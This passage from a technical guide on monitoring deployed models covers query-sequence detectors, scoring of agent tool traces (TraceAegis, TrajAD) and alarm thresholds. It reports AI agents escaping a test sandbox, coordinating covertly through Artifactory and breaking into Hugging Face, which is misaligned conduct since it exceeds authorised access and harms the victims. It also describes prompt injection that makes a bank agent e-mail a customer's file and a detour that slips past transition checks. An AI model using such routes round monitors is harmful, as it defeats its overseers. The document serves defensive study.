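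The method first groups similar queries, using fingerprints like Blacklight's but with some random rounding. Once a group has at least 15 queries, the method takes the answer the model chose for the first query and looks up the probability the model gave that answer for each query in the group. It then applies the Ljung–Box test, a standard check for whether the values in a series depend on earlier ones, and raises an alarm if the p-value is below 0.025. Because this test removes false alarms, the grouping step can use a looser definition of similarity.

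Lee and colleagues compared the method with Blacklight on four kinds of query sequence, using 100 sequences of each kind and 50 queries per sequence. The table gives the number of sequences flagged on ImageNet. The tuned version of Blacklight used settings chosen for the best overall accuracy.

| Kind of sequence | Blacklight | Blacklight, tuned | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 100 | 41 | 100 |
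| Successive camera stills | 96 | 0 | 0 |
| One picture with random noise added | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Unrelated pictures | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Blacklight could avoid false alarms about camera stills only by missing most of the attacks, while the new method separated attacks from stills perfectly. In a harder test that mixed attack queries with thousands of ordinary pictures and shuffled stills, the new method produced some false alarms on ImageNet, partly because different pictures had similar backgrounds.

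But some harmless sequences also have a trend. As a car approaches a road sign, the model should become steadily more certain of what the sign says. If a bank customer raises the loan amount step by step, the probability of approval will fall steadily. The tests didn't include sequences like these, and the method might flag them. It is also slower than Blacklight, raising its first alarm after about 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. The bank can use it only if its log holds the exact probabilities.

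### Accounts, short buffers and offline attacks

Detectors that keep a separate history for each account, such as PRADA and the 2019 method, become weaker when an attacker spreads queries over many accounts. Storing all accounts' queries together solves this but may create new false alarms. Two strangers rarely send nearly identical photographs, but a loan form has only a few dozen fields, so two honest applicants may fill it in almost identically. All the results above come from images, so a bank would have to measure the false alarm rate on its own applications.

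No service can keep every query forever, and a patient attacker can wait until it deletes the old ones. Chen and colleagues calculated that their most effective attack would take more than a year to complete unnoticed if the service kept queries for 100 hours, but about four days if it kept them for one hour. Li and colleagues estimated that if Blacklight deleted its fingerprints daily, the fastest attack they tested would take about three years.

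These estimates depend on the attack needing many queries. In Wang and colleagues' tests, an attack that uses the model's probabilities needed only 17 queries on average to fool an undefended CIFAR-10 model. A detector that waits for 50 queries from the same account would usually miss it. Hiding the probabilities from callers blocks this attack, but other attacks work with labels alone.

An attacker who will accept any mistake doesn't need to search around one input. Chen and colleagues' classifier was 92 per cent accurate, so an attacker sending unrelated pictures could expect an error after about 13 of them. Wang and colleagues also report that attackers who adapted their queries to the detector have defeated several of these systems, including the 2019 method and Blacklight.

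None of these detectors can catch an attack prepared offline on a copy of the model. PRADA may catch the copying, but not if the attacker trained the copy on other data. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest combining stateful detection with a model that is harder to fool. They trained a CIFAR-10 model on adversarial images made for several other models. This cut the success rate of one simple offline attack from 73.8 to 14.4 per cent, but raised the model's error rate on ordinary images from 7.8 to 14.6 per cent.

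## Comparing the action sequences of AI agents

Stateful detectors look for many queries that resemble one another. The log of an AI agent that someone has tricked may instead show a few quite different actions that the agent performs every day, unusual only in their order.

Suppose the bank hands its customer service to an agent, a language model with five tools. It can verify a caller's identity, read a customer's file, search the bank's help pages, send an e-mail to an outside address and close the case. A customer asks how much of her loan is left, and the agent leaves this trace:

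| Step | Tool call | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Verify identity | Customer number, code word | Confirmed |
| 2 | Read file | Customer number | 8,400 euros outstanding |
| 3 | Close case | Answer to the customer | Closed |

Another customer forwards a letter from a supposed debt adviser and asks what it means. The letter contains an instruction in white type to e-mail the customer's file to the adviser, and the agent follows it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The trace is now "verify identity, read file, send e-mail, close case".

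### Counting which call follows which

The bank can check the order against a table of transitions, which gives the frequency with which each call directly followed another in past traces. Suppose the log holds 1,000 traces. In 600 of them, the agent verified the caller, read the file and closed the case. In 200, it also searched the help pages before closing. The other 200 began with a general question, so the agent went straight to the help pages, e-mailed the enquirer a link and closed the case. Dividing each count by the total for its row gives these frequencies:

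| Last call | Verify | Read file | Search help | Send e-mail | Close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Start) | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Verify | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Read file | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Search help | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Send e-mail | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

To score a trace of $n$ calls $a_1,\dots,a_n$, the bank multiplies the frequencies of its transitions, with $a_0$ standing for the start:

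$$P=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p(a_t\mid a_{t-1})$$

The trace for the customer who asked about her loan scores 0.80 × 1.00 × 0.75 = 0.60. The trace with the stolen file scores 0.80 × 1.00 × 0 × 1.00 = 0, because the agent had never sent an e-mail directly after reading a file.

A single unseen transition therefore makes the whole product zero, so an agent that did one new thing gets the same score as an agent that did only new things. The usual remedy is to add 1 to every count before dividing. The transition from reading to e-mailing then has a frequency of 1/805, or 0.0012, and the whole trace scores about 0.001, compared with 0.59 for the ordinary one. The bank can take the negative logarithm of the product to get an anomaly score that is higher for more unusual traces. This score is 6.9 for the trace with the new transition and 0.5 for the ordinary one.

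Long traces get a low product even if nothing is wrong with them. Twenty transitions with a frequency of 0.8 each multiply to about 0.01. Taking the $n$-th root of the product corrects for length, but it can also hide one strange step in a long trace. If 39 transitions have a frequency of 0.8 and one has 0.0012, the result falls only from 0.80 to 0.68. The bank should also check the rarest single transition in each trace.

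The table also covers only pairs of consecutive calls. If the instructions in the letter are to search the help pages before sending the e-mail, every transition in the trace is familiar. The score is 0.80 × 1.00 × 0.25 × 0.50 × 1.00 = 0.10, the same as for an honest answer to a general question. Counting runs of three calls, much as Hofmeyr and colleagues did with system calls, would expose the detour, because the agent has never read a file, searched the help pages and sent an e-mail in that order. But an agent with 30 tools has 27,000 possible runs of three, and many harmless ones will be missing from the log.

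No table of this kind can tell whether the agent read the right customer's file, since it holds only the names of the tools.

### TraceAegis

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TRACEAEGIS*, tried to check both the order and the content of an agent's tool calls. Their detector gets its data from a gateway, a program that passes messages between an agent and its tools and records each call's input, output and position in the sequence. The detector doesn't need the agent's prompts or reasoning, which a company that rents its agent often can't see.

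One test agent directs patients to hospital departments. For a patient with ankle pain and psychological complaints, it looks up keywords for the symptoms, uses a tool to find suitable departments, and then fetches checklists from orthopaedics and psychiatry. It may fetch the two checklists in either order, and a transition table built from runs with only one order would classify the other as new.

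TraceAegis avoids this by assigning each tool to a level. It starts with the earliest position at which the tool appears in any past trace, then adjusts the levels until they fit all the traces. Orthopaedics and psychiatry end up on the same level, so their order doesn't matter. The program then splits the trace into two units that both run from the keywords through the recommendation, one ending at orthopaedics and the other at psychiatry.

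A language model then turns the past units into rules. If earlier patients with knee pain and arm pain went to orthopaedics, the rule for that department lists both complaints. TraceAegis first checks whether each unit in a new trace has occurred before. If so, the language model compares the content with the rule. It accepts a condition if at least one item is similar in meaning, and ignores extra items. This tolerance should prevent some false alarms, but an attack with one plausible detail might also pass.

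The second test agent handles purchase requests at a car manufacturer. For each agent, the researchers generated 1,300 ordinary traces and 300 abnormal ones. In half of the abnormal traces, the actions came in an unseen order, for instance because a tool's reply told the agent to ignore its previous instructions. In the other half, the order was familiar but the content was wrong, as when the agent sent a patient with back pain to psychiatry.

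The table compares the detection rates of five language models when they judge the traces on their own and when they work as part of TraceAegis.

| Model | Hospital, alone | Hospital, TraceAegis | Purchasing, alone | Purchasing, TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.0% | 93.3% | 34.7% | 71.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 77.7% | 97.0% | 49.0% | 93.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58.3% | 94.0% | 39.0% | 86.3% |
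| Qwen3 235B | 81.8% | 96.7% | 75.3% | 93.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.7% | 96.3% | 75.7% | 93.3% |

Some of this gain came with more false alarms. The published figures are consistent with a test of 300 ordinary and 300 abnormal traces per agent. If that was the test, TraceAegis raised GPT-OSS's false-alarm rate at the hospital from 2 to about 8 per cent, and DeepSeek's in purchasing from 4 to 7 per cent, but lowered DeepSeek's at the hospital from 5 to about 3 per cent.

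In purchasing, TraceAegis caught all 150 traces whose actions came in an unseen order, whichever model it used. A plain transition table might have done as well on these, but the researchers didn't test one. Traces with wrong content in a familiar order were harder to detect. With GPT-OSS, TraceAegis found 130 of the 150, while GPT-OSS alone found 13. With Gemma, TraceAegis found only 64.

Splitting the traces into units was essential. Without that step, the GPT-OSS version detected only 57.7 per cent of the abnormal hospital traces and, by the same arithmetic, flagged about three quarters of the ordinary ones.

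Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis at a technology company, on an agent that searches software for vulnerabilities. The agent normally collects context, prepares it, analyses the code, checks the result by running the software and writes a report. The company's testers hid instructions in a configuration file that the agent would fetch. In one variant, the instructions made the agent write the report before checking the result. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 such manipulated sequences. The researchers give no false-alarm rate for this trial, so it is unclear how much work false alarms would create in daily use.

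All three agents follow a nearly fixed workflow. An agent that writes software or does research may solve the same task in a different order each time, and the levels that TraceAegis derives from that agent's past traces would then exclude far fewer action sequences.

### TrajAD

An operator who has just installed an agent has no past traces to compare with. The method in *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) doesn't need them. They trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, to read a trace, judge whether it is faulty, and give the number of the first faulty step. The agent can then go back to the point before the error instead of starting again.

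The training data came from AgentBank, a public collection of successful agent traces. The researchers kept 34,436 of 37,625 traces after checking their reasoning, then had a language model insert a fault into each and write a continuation consistent with it. This worked for 31,742 traces. The researchers paired these with their originals to form a dataset of 63,484 traces from 13 tasks in mathematics, reasoning, programming, web browsing and the control of simulated robots. Human reviewers checked 500 of them and agreed with the labelled type of fault in 96.2 per cent of cases and with its labelled position in 94.5 per cent.

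The faults are of three kinds: the agent fails at its task, takes unnecessary steps, or carries on when the task is impossible or already finished. These are mistakes rather than attacks, and an attack in which the agent efficiently e-mails a file to a thief might not resemble any of them.

The researchers held back a tenth of the traces for testing. They report an F1 score, which combines the detection rate with precision (the share of alarms that are right) and reaches 100 per cent only if both do. TrajAD's F1 score, averaged over faulty and sound traces, was 81.8 per cent, compared with 70.4 for the same model without the training and 67.9 for an untrained model twice the size. TrajAD identified the right step and gave a roughly matching description of the fault in 53.8 per cent of cases, while none of the four untrained models reached 10 per cent. None of these models had more than 8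 billion parameters, so the results don't show how TrajAD compares with the strongest models.

When TrajAD was trained on four of the five fields and tested on the fifth, simulated robots, its F1 score was 83.1 per cent, almost the same as when it was trained on all five. Its score for finding the faulty step fell more, from 52.5 to 38.3 per cent. TrajAD therefore seems to have learned something about faults in general, although it needs examples from a field to locate faults there well.

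Of the two detectors, only TraceAegis uses a baseline as this reference defines the term. It would check the bank's agent against that agent's own past behaviour. TrajAD checks for behaviour that resembles faulty traces in other people's data, so it can work from the first day, but it can detect behaviour that is new for the agent only if that behaviour also looks like a mistake.

### A warning from older log detectors

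High scores on a prepared dataset have misled researchers in this field before. *Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning* (Le and Zhang, 2022) re-examined five neural networks designed to detect faults in the logs of large computer systems. Several had published F1 scores above 0.9. One of them, DeepLog, predicts the next log event and raises an alarm if a different one follows. It works like a transition table but bases each prediction on more of the preceding events.

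Le and Zhang first changed how they chose the training data. On a Blue Gene/L supercomputer's log of about 4.7 million messages, DeepLog scored 0.927 when they shuffled the log before dividing it into training and test data. When they trained it on the first 80 per cent of the log and tested it on the rest, it scored 0.426. The detection rate rose from 90 to 99 per cent, but the false-alarm rate also rose, from 1 to 56 per cent. Shuffling had let the network learn from events that came after the ones in the test. Without shuffling, DeepLog treated every new kind of event as an anomaly.

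The scores of two networks trained on labelled anomalies as well as normal events fell much less than DeepLog's, from 0.981 to 0.967 and from 0.978 to 0.908. An operator who wants to catch new attacks has no labelled examples of them, so DeepLog's drop is more relevant.

How Le and Zhang cut the log into sequences also mattered. With the data in chronological order, DeepLog scored 0.426 on one-hour pieces and 0.227 on pieces of 20 messages. It scored 0.998 on sequences that each held the messages from one part of the machine. However, they drew the training data for that last test at random, and 45 per cent of the sequences contained an anomaly, so the grouping may explain only part of the improvement.

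The scores fell further when anomalies were rare. On the log of a file system, DeepLog's F1 score was 0.978 when 15 per cent of the sequences were abnormal and 0.640 when 0.1 per cent were. When anomalies are common, even a useless detector can get a high F1 score. On the shuffled log of Spirit, another supercomputer, DeepLog scored 0.929 while raising an alarm on 61 per cent of the normal sequences.

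Neither TraceAegis nor TrajAD reports training on earlier traces and testing on later ones. The date may make little difference for synthetic traces from a single experiment, but a bank changes its tools and updates its model, and the published figures don't measure how well detection works after such changes.

Each faulty trace in TrajAD's dataset is a copy of a sound one up to the fault, which creates a further risk. The researchers don't state whether they kept each pair on the same side of the split. If they didn't, the model could have seen the original of a faulty test trace during training, and might recognise the change without having learned what makes it a fault. The researchers did notice a related problem. When models had to give only the number of the faulty step, they could score about 71.5 per cent, often without identifying what was wrong, so the researchers also required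 a description.

Half of the traces in each test were abnormal. If one trace in 1,000 were an attack, fewer than 3 per cent of TraceAegis's alarms would be real, even at its best result in the hospital test.

Both benchmarks also use the convenient grouping of one complete task by one agent per trace. A real attack could be spread across several tasks or agents.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

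In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents were looking for the solutions to their test tasks. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Both companies have published accounts of the incident, which provide unusually detailed evidence of how action records can be used.

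Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before it knew who was behind it. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model sorts the signals from the company's security systems, and a connection between several of these signals exposed the attack. Hugging Face calls this system an anomaly-detection pipeline but doesn't explain what the system compares the signals with. The case therefore supports combining several records, but it isn't evidence for using a baseline of past behaviour.

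The records were most useful after the attack, when Hugging Face had AI agents go through more than 17,000 logged events to establish the order of the attack, find out which credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands, so it ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

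Hugging Face published a technical timeline of the attack on 28 July (Willison, 2026). According to the timeline, as quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), investigators recovered about 17,600 actions over four and a half days and sorted them into about 6,280 clusters. They relied mostly on logs that the agent had left in a code sandbox it was using, which they matched with records from Hugging Face's own platform. Without the sandbox logs, they would have had to work mainly from the agent's effects on Hugging Face's systems.

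OpenAI had received warnings too. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected something scanning the research network for open ports. The staff on duty traced this to the hacking test and found that the agents were using Artifactory, a program for distributing software packages, as a message board. They advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after heavy use had made Artifactory unavailable, another alert led investigators to signs that an intruder had gained administrator rights. They took the installation offline and closed the gaps they knew of. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents found a new way out the next day.

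Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the report that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. In June, at least, the log contained the evidence and the alarm worked, but the people who investigated judged the activity acceptable. A port scan can easily be mistaken for legitimate work when the agents' task is to break into software.

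On 19 July, after the break-in, the monitoring tool reported unusual calls to OpenAI's identity system, and this alert led to the discovery. Investigators then searched an outside account that the agents had used for storage and found credentials for Hugging Face. Each company had only part of the evidence until Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation and that the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server appeared in its findings.

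OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of agents in training and testing. It says the monitors examine an agent's written reasoning, tool calls and sequences of activity for signs of deception, cheating, data theft and similar behaviour. It does not say that they compare a sequence with past ones. OpenAI's report uses the term "common monitoring baseline" to mean a minimum level of monitoring across its research systems, not a record of past behaviour.

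OpenAI also claims that its present monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI made the claim knowing what to look for, and it gives no false-alarm rate. In preliminary experiments, a second model that reviews individual tool calls before the agent makes them would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each trace tested, so the incident does not prove that monitoring has to cover whole sequences.

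A baseline of past traces would have had two problems here. First, the agents had been leaving one another notes in Artifactory since May, so a reference set from May and June could have contained the behaviour that the detector was meant to flag. Second, the attack was spread over many agents. On 10 July, one found 14 Hugging Face credentials and posted them on the message board. The next day, another published a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers reveal confidential files, and agents in other tests then repeated the technique. A detector that scored each agent's trace separately would have captured only fragments of the attack. To follow all of it, the detector would have had to join the traces of agents that were unrelated in OpenAI's test design.

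## Setting the alarm threshold and handling alarms

When OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged the port scan in June, someone investigated. But a detector on a busy model can raise so many alarms that most go unread. The operator therefore has to set the threshold according to how many alarms the reviewers can check.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the bank also uses a model to approve card payments. The model makes 1,000,000 decisions a day, and 100 of the payments are attacks. If the detector has a detection rate of 95 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, it catches 95 attacks but also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 ordinary payments, so only about 9 per cent of the alarms are real.

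If $\pi$ is the share of decisions that are attacks, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the precision of the alarms is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01 per cent would raise precision from 8.7 to 49 per cent without changing the detection rate, whereas catching every attack would raise it only to 9.1 per cent.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this reasoning to computer security. The base rate is the share of attacks among all events, and the fallacy is to ignore it when judging an alarm. Axelsson imagined a small installation that produces a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. If ten records count as one event, a security officer has to find 2 events among 100,000. If the detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm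 on 1 in 100,000 harmless events, two thirds of its alarms are real, but if it raises one on 1 in 1,000, about 2 per cent are.

Axelsson then compared published test results with the rate of 1 in 100,000. Two statistical anomaly detectors had rates at least ten times higher, while some methods that check sequences of system calls came close to it. He found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate. Studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most people lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

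### Sommer and Paxson's critique, and some replies

In *Outside the Closed World*, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson (2010) asked why so few organisations used machine-learning anomaly detectors on their networks despite years of research. One reason they gave was that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at finding new ones. Another was that mistakes are unusually harmful. A poor book recommendation does a shop little harm, whereas a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed intrusion can do serious damage. They also described a "semantic gap" between the detector's report that something is unusual and the analyst's need to know what it means.

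They advised researchers using the method to choose a narrow task and find out what their detector was responding to. A loan model's log meets part of their criticism because it is narrower than network traffic, with the same few dozen fields in every record. But the loan officer who sees a score of 31 still has to work out why the application is unusual.

In *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 in security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's systems. The practitioners confirmed that their tools raised many false positives, but attributed most of them to "benign triggers", alarms about something real that has a legitimate explanation, such as an outdated program that the organisation has decided to keep. A more accurate score would not remove these alarms, because what they report is true. The reviewer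 needs background information instead, for example that the customer is a farmer.

The operator can also wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the same base-rate problem and offers waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every signal or ignoring them all. Suppose 100 of the bank's 1,000,000 accounts belong to attackers, and every account makes two payments. If the bank acts only when both payments raise an alarm, it catches about 90 attackers and stops about one honest customer. This assumes the two alarms are independent, which is optimistic. A farmer who has just bought a tractor may well buy a trailer next, and both payments will look strange. Waiting also lets the first fraudulent payment through.

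Combining different signals can help too. Roelofs and colleagues (2024) did this at a company with more than 50,000 employees and report that their model found all 592 attacks with two false positives. The 592 can include only attacks that somebody has identified, but the result shows that high precision is possible even with a low base rate.

Low precision may be acceptable. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious commands that produced far more false positives than its developers expected. They attributed these to the base rate, but still preferred having analysts sort through false alarms to missing real attacks. At the bank, if a review costs 5 euros and a missed attack 500, checking all 1,095 alarms costs 5,475 euros and can prevent losses of 47,500. A review pays for itself if the probability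 of an attack exceeds the cost of the review divided by the loss from a missed attack, here 1 per cent. The bank only gets this benefit if its staff stay attentive through all the alarms.

### Setting the threshold from ordinary decisions

The bank can choose a false-alarm rate and set the threshold using the scores of ordinary decisions it kept out of the reference set. With 999 of these scores, it gets a rate of 1 per cent by flagging any new decision that scores above the tenth-highest, and a rate of 0.1 per cent by flagging only those that score above all 999.

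With 999 set-aside decisions, the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 1,000, so the bank cannot set a lower false-alarm rate. At a million payments a day, that rate produces an average of about 1,000 false alarms daily. To reach Axelsson's rate of 1 in 100,000, the bank needs at least 99,999 set-aside decisions.

The number of false alarms also depends much more on which decisions the bank happens to set aside than it would at a rate of 1 per cent, because the threshold depends on the single highest score. Nine banks in ten would get between 50 and 3,000 false alarms a day. With 9,999 set-aside decisions, the bank could use the tenth-highest score and keep the same average rate, and the range would narrow to between about 540 and 1,570. Changes in the bank's customers will later make any of these thresholds less accurate.

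Some operators fit a smooth curve to the logged scores and use it to estimate probabilities for scores above the highest in the log. A curve fitted to 999 scores can give a probability of one in a million, but that number comes from the curve's assumed shape in a range where the bank has no data.

When scores are whole numbers, there may also be no threshold that gives exactly the intended false-alarm rate. For example, if 0.3 per cent of ordinary approvals differ from their nearest predecessor in 31 or more trees and 0.08 per cent differ in 32 or more, no threshold on the OC-score gives a rate of exactly 0.1 per cent.

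### Setting the threshold from review capacity

Alternatively, the bank can start from the number of alarms its staff can handle. If a review takes 12 minutes, one person can do 40 in an eight-hour day, and a team of five can do 200. The bank then chooses the threshold that would have produced about 200 alarms a day in recent weeks.

Suppose this stricter threshold catches 70 of the 100 attacks and raises 130 false alarms. The detection rate falls from 95 to 70 per cent, but the team finds more attacks because it has time to review all 200 alarms. Under the old threshold, it could have reviewed only 200 of the 1,095 alarms, and would have found about 17 attacks by picking at random.

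The bank could also review the 200 highest scores each day. This makes the workload predictable, but the team gets 200 alarms even on a quiet day and no more than 200 during a large attack. The ranking also isn't final until the end of the day, after card payments have gone through. A fixed threshold lets the bank react at once, and a sudden rise in alarms is itself a warning.

### Why the area under the ROC curve is a poor guide

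The bank makes a million decisions a day, so it can use only the far left of the ROC curve, where false alarms are rare. False-alarm rates below 0.1 per cent take up a thousandth of the plot's width, so they contribute at most 0.001 to the area under the curve. The rest of the area depends on thresholds that the bank would never choose.

As a result, the detector with the larger area can be worse. Suppose detector A scores 60 per cent of attacks above almost all ordinary payments and cannot distinguish the other attacks from ordinary payments. Its area is about 0.80, and it can find 60 attacks a day with 100 false alarms. Detector B scores every attack above 95 per cent of ordinary payments but below the other 5 per cent. Its area is 0.95, but it raises 50,000 false alarms before it finds any attacks.

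Most of the results for the OC-score and the activation detectors are areas of this kind, so a bank can't tell from them how those detectors would perform at a usable threshold. A more informative test reports the detection rate at a fixed, very low false-alarm rate, and includes enough ordinary decisions to measure that false-alarm rate. The 2,500 ordinary examples in the OC-score tests are too few to measure a rate of 1 in 100,000.

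### Learning from analysts' verdicts

Every review ends with a verdict, which the bank can use to improve the detector. In *AI 2* (2016), Veeramachaneni, Arnaldo and colleagues at MIT and the security company PatternEx presented AI2, an early system built on this idea. They tested it on three months of logs from a large web platform, totaling 3.6 billion lines. The attacks in the logs included takeovers of customers' accounts and new accounts opened with stolen credit cards.

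AI2 condenses the log into 24 numbers per user per day, such as the money spent or the time from login to checkout. Three outlier detectors score each row of 24 numbers. Two compress the row and measure the error when reconstructing it, and the third estimates how rare its combination of values is. The system converts the three scores into probabilities and averages them.

At first, analysts review the users with the highest averages and label them as normal or as a type of attack. The system then trains a random forest to predict these labels. After that, half of each day's cases come from the outlier detectors and half from the forest, and the system retrains both daily. The forest finds more attacks like those the analysts have confirmed, while the outlier detectors can still find new kinds.

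With 100 reviews a day over 12 weeks, the outlier detectors alone found 42 of the 318 known attacks. AI2 found 143 when it started without labels and 211 when it started with 28 days of old labels. Veeramachaneni and colleagues report a 3.41-fold improvement, which compares AI2 without old labels to the outlier detectors alone.

The AI2 paper also claims a fivefold cut in false positives. In the final week, AI2 detected 86.8 per cent of the attacks with 200 reviews a day, while the outlier detectors reached 73.7 per cent with 1,000. The cut so largely reflects the smaller number of reviews, but finding more attacks with a fifth of the reviews is still a large gain.

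Even then, nearly all reviews were of harmless users. The rates imply that about 33 of the 1,400 cases reviewed that week, or 2.4 per cent, were attacks. A perfect detector would have done little better, because there were only 38 known attacks that week and the team would still have had to fill its quota of reviews.

The paper calls the 12 weeks both a deployment and a simulation, so it is unclear whether analysts judged the cases as they arose or existing attack reports were used in place of their verdicts. Unreported attacks counted as ordinary behaviour. A bank could look for such attacks by randomly reviewing decisions that raised no alarm, but if one in 10,000 decisions is an attack, 200 reviews a day would find one attack every 50 days on average.

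### Alarm volumes in the field

Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), examined 115 million alerts that a network monitoring tool produced between 2018 and 2022 for the security operations centre of a US supercomputing institute. The centre had nine staff and received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01 per cent of the alerts were connected to successful attacks. At least 27 per cent were about failed attempts, and 49 per cent were benign triggers.

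Alerts outnumber separate cases because one case can set off many alerts. In one attack, a compromised server scanned 250 outside computers, which set off a single alert, and then made 1,069 login attempts, each of which set off its own alert. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that detection rules without a limit on repeated alerts caused significantly more work for analysts. The bank can reduce this work by grouping alarms that share a caller or have similar inputs.

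Four of the 11 successful attacks in the period could not be detected from the institute's network alerts, and reducing false alarms would not have changed that. All these figures come from one research institution with an unusually open network, and they describe alerts from predefined rules, not anomaly scores for a model's decisions.

Newer tests use real alerts but are mostly offline, meaning researchers run a method on stored records after analysts have judged them. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) compares an isolation forest with two other methods on 74,909 alerts that analysts had labelled. It trains the methods on earlier alerts, tests them on later ones, and limits how many harmless alerts they may pass on. The test alerts contained only 503 different patterns, so the comparison mainly measures how well the methods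 rank groups of similar alerts. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) lists one study whose method learned from analysts' feedback only in simulation, and another that used real logs from a single organisation.

Language models now also help sort alerts, but *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) concludes that automated methods do not yet reliably keep both missed attacks and needless escalations low. In a live trial described in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a language-model assistant gathered evidence from several systems and drafted reports, while analysts made the final decisions. No one seems to have published a field measurement of precision for a detector that compares a model's decisions with the model's own log.

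### Matching the response to the cost of a mistake

OWASP recommends choosing a response based on how certain the detection is, what kind of threat it indicates and how much harm could follow.

| Response | Cost if the caller is honest | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Record only | None | Weak evidence and a small possible loss |
| Abstain | No automatic answer | Another way to decide exists |
| Ask for human review | A delay, and staff time | A large loan that can wait a day |
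| Slow the caller | Waiting between queries | A long series of similar queries |
| Block | A refused payment or a closed account | Strong evidence, or a loss that nobody can reverse |
| Roll back the model | Every customer loses the newer version | Signs that someone has tampered with the model or its data |

If the bank blocked every flagged payment in the opening example, it would refuse more than ten honest payments for each attack it stopped. It can avoid many of these refusals by setting a lower threshold for review and a higher one for blocking. Shops need an answer on card payments within seconds, so for these the bank might ask the customer for a second proof of identity instead of sending the case to a reviewer.

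Slowing a caller's queries inconveniences an honest customer only slightly but can delay an attacker a lot. OWASP calculates that an attack with 10,000 queries takes about seven days at one query a minute. But an attack that needs only 17 queries, like the fastest one against image models described earlier, would take 17 minutes.

An AI agent may keep acting while people investigate the alarm. OWASP therefore advises operators to withdraw its passwords and tool access or isolate its session, so that stopping it does not depend on the agent following instructions. Operators should also preserve the logs before resetting anything, since a rollback can destroy the evidence.

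### Attackers who flood the reviewers

If the bank's staff review the 200 highest scores, an attacker who sends 1,000 harmless but very strange payments can push a real attack off the list. Axelsson mentions old advice for burglars to tackle an alarm system during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

Grouping also helps against flooding, because 1,000 similar decoys become one case. The attacker may then hide the real attack inside the group, so a reviewer should open the payments with the largest possible loss as well as a typical one. The bank can also slow flooding by limiting queries per caller, and it can reserve part of the team's time for alarms from other callers.

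Reviewers under pressure may also add exceptions that suppress a whole category of alarms. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, studied such exceptions in a public collection of security detection rules. Over nine years, maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7 per cent of the exceptions were still in force three years after being added. These counts come from an automatic test that was right about 83 per cent of the time when it reported a new exception.

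Many of the exceptions are easy to abuse. A program without special privileges can satisfy 64.1 per cent of those that depend on a file's name or location by choosing a suitable filename. The bank would make the same mistake if, after a week of alarms about farmers, it exempted every payment with "tractor" in the description. It could instead exempt specific customers it has checked and give each exemption an expiry date, so that someone has to decide whether to renew it.

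## How the baseline goes out of date and how to renew it

When an exemption expires, the bank has to review it. The rest of the baseline needs expiry dates too, because a change in the bank's customers can raise the number of alarms at the same threshold from 200 a day in spring to 600 in autumn without any attack.

### Three kinds of drift

Suppose the bank built its baseline in spring and then advertised at universities. By autumn, students make up 15 per cent of applicants instead of 2 per cent. This change in the inputs is called covariate shift. In a recession, the share of borrowers who default might rise from 4 to 8 per cent, a change in outcomes called label shift. The relation between inputs and outcomes can also change, which is concept drift in the strict sense. If interest rates rise sharply, a household that spends 40 per cent of its income on debts may default in autumn, although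 a household with an identical application would have repaid in spring.

Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) define the three kinds this way in *Transcending Transcend*, but add that in practice it can be extremely hard to tell how much of a model's error comes from each. Security researchers therefore tend to call all three concept drift. They also use the term for changes that attackers cause, since malware writers keep altering their software to escape detection.

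The new students cause false alarms because their applications are far from any in the reference set. If the relation between applications and outcomes changes instead, there are no such false alarms, because the applications look the same as before. But the reference set then contains approvals that the bank would no longer want to repeat, and new applications like them still get low anomaly scores. The bank can detect a change in the inputs from the applications alone, but it usually needs outcomes to detect a change in the relation.

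### Changes that the model itself causes

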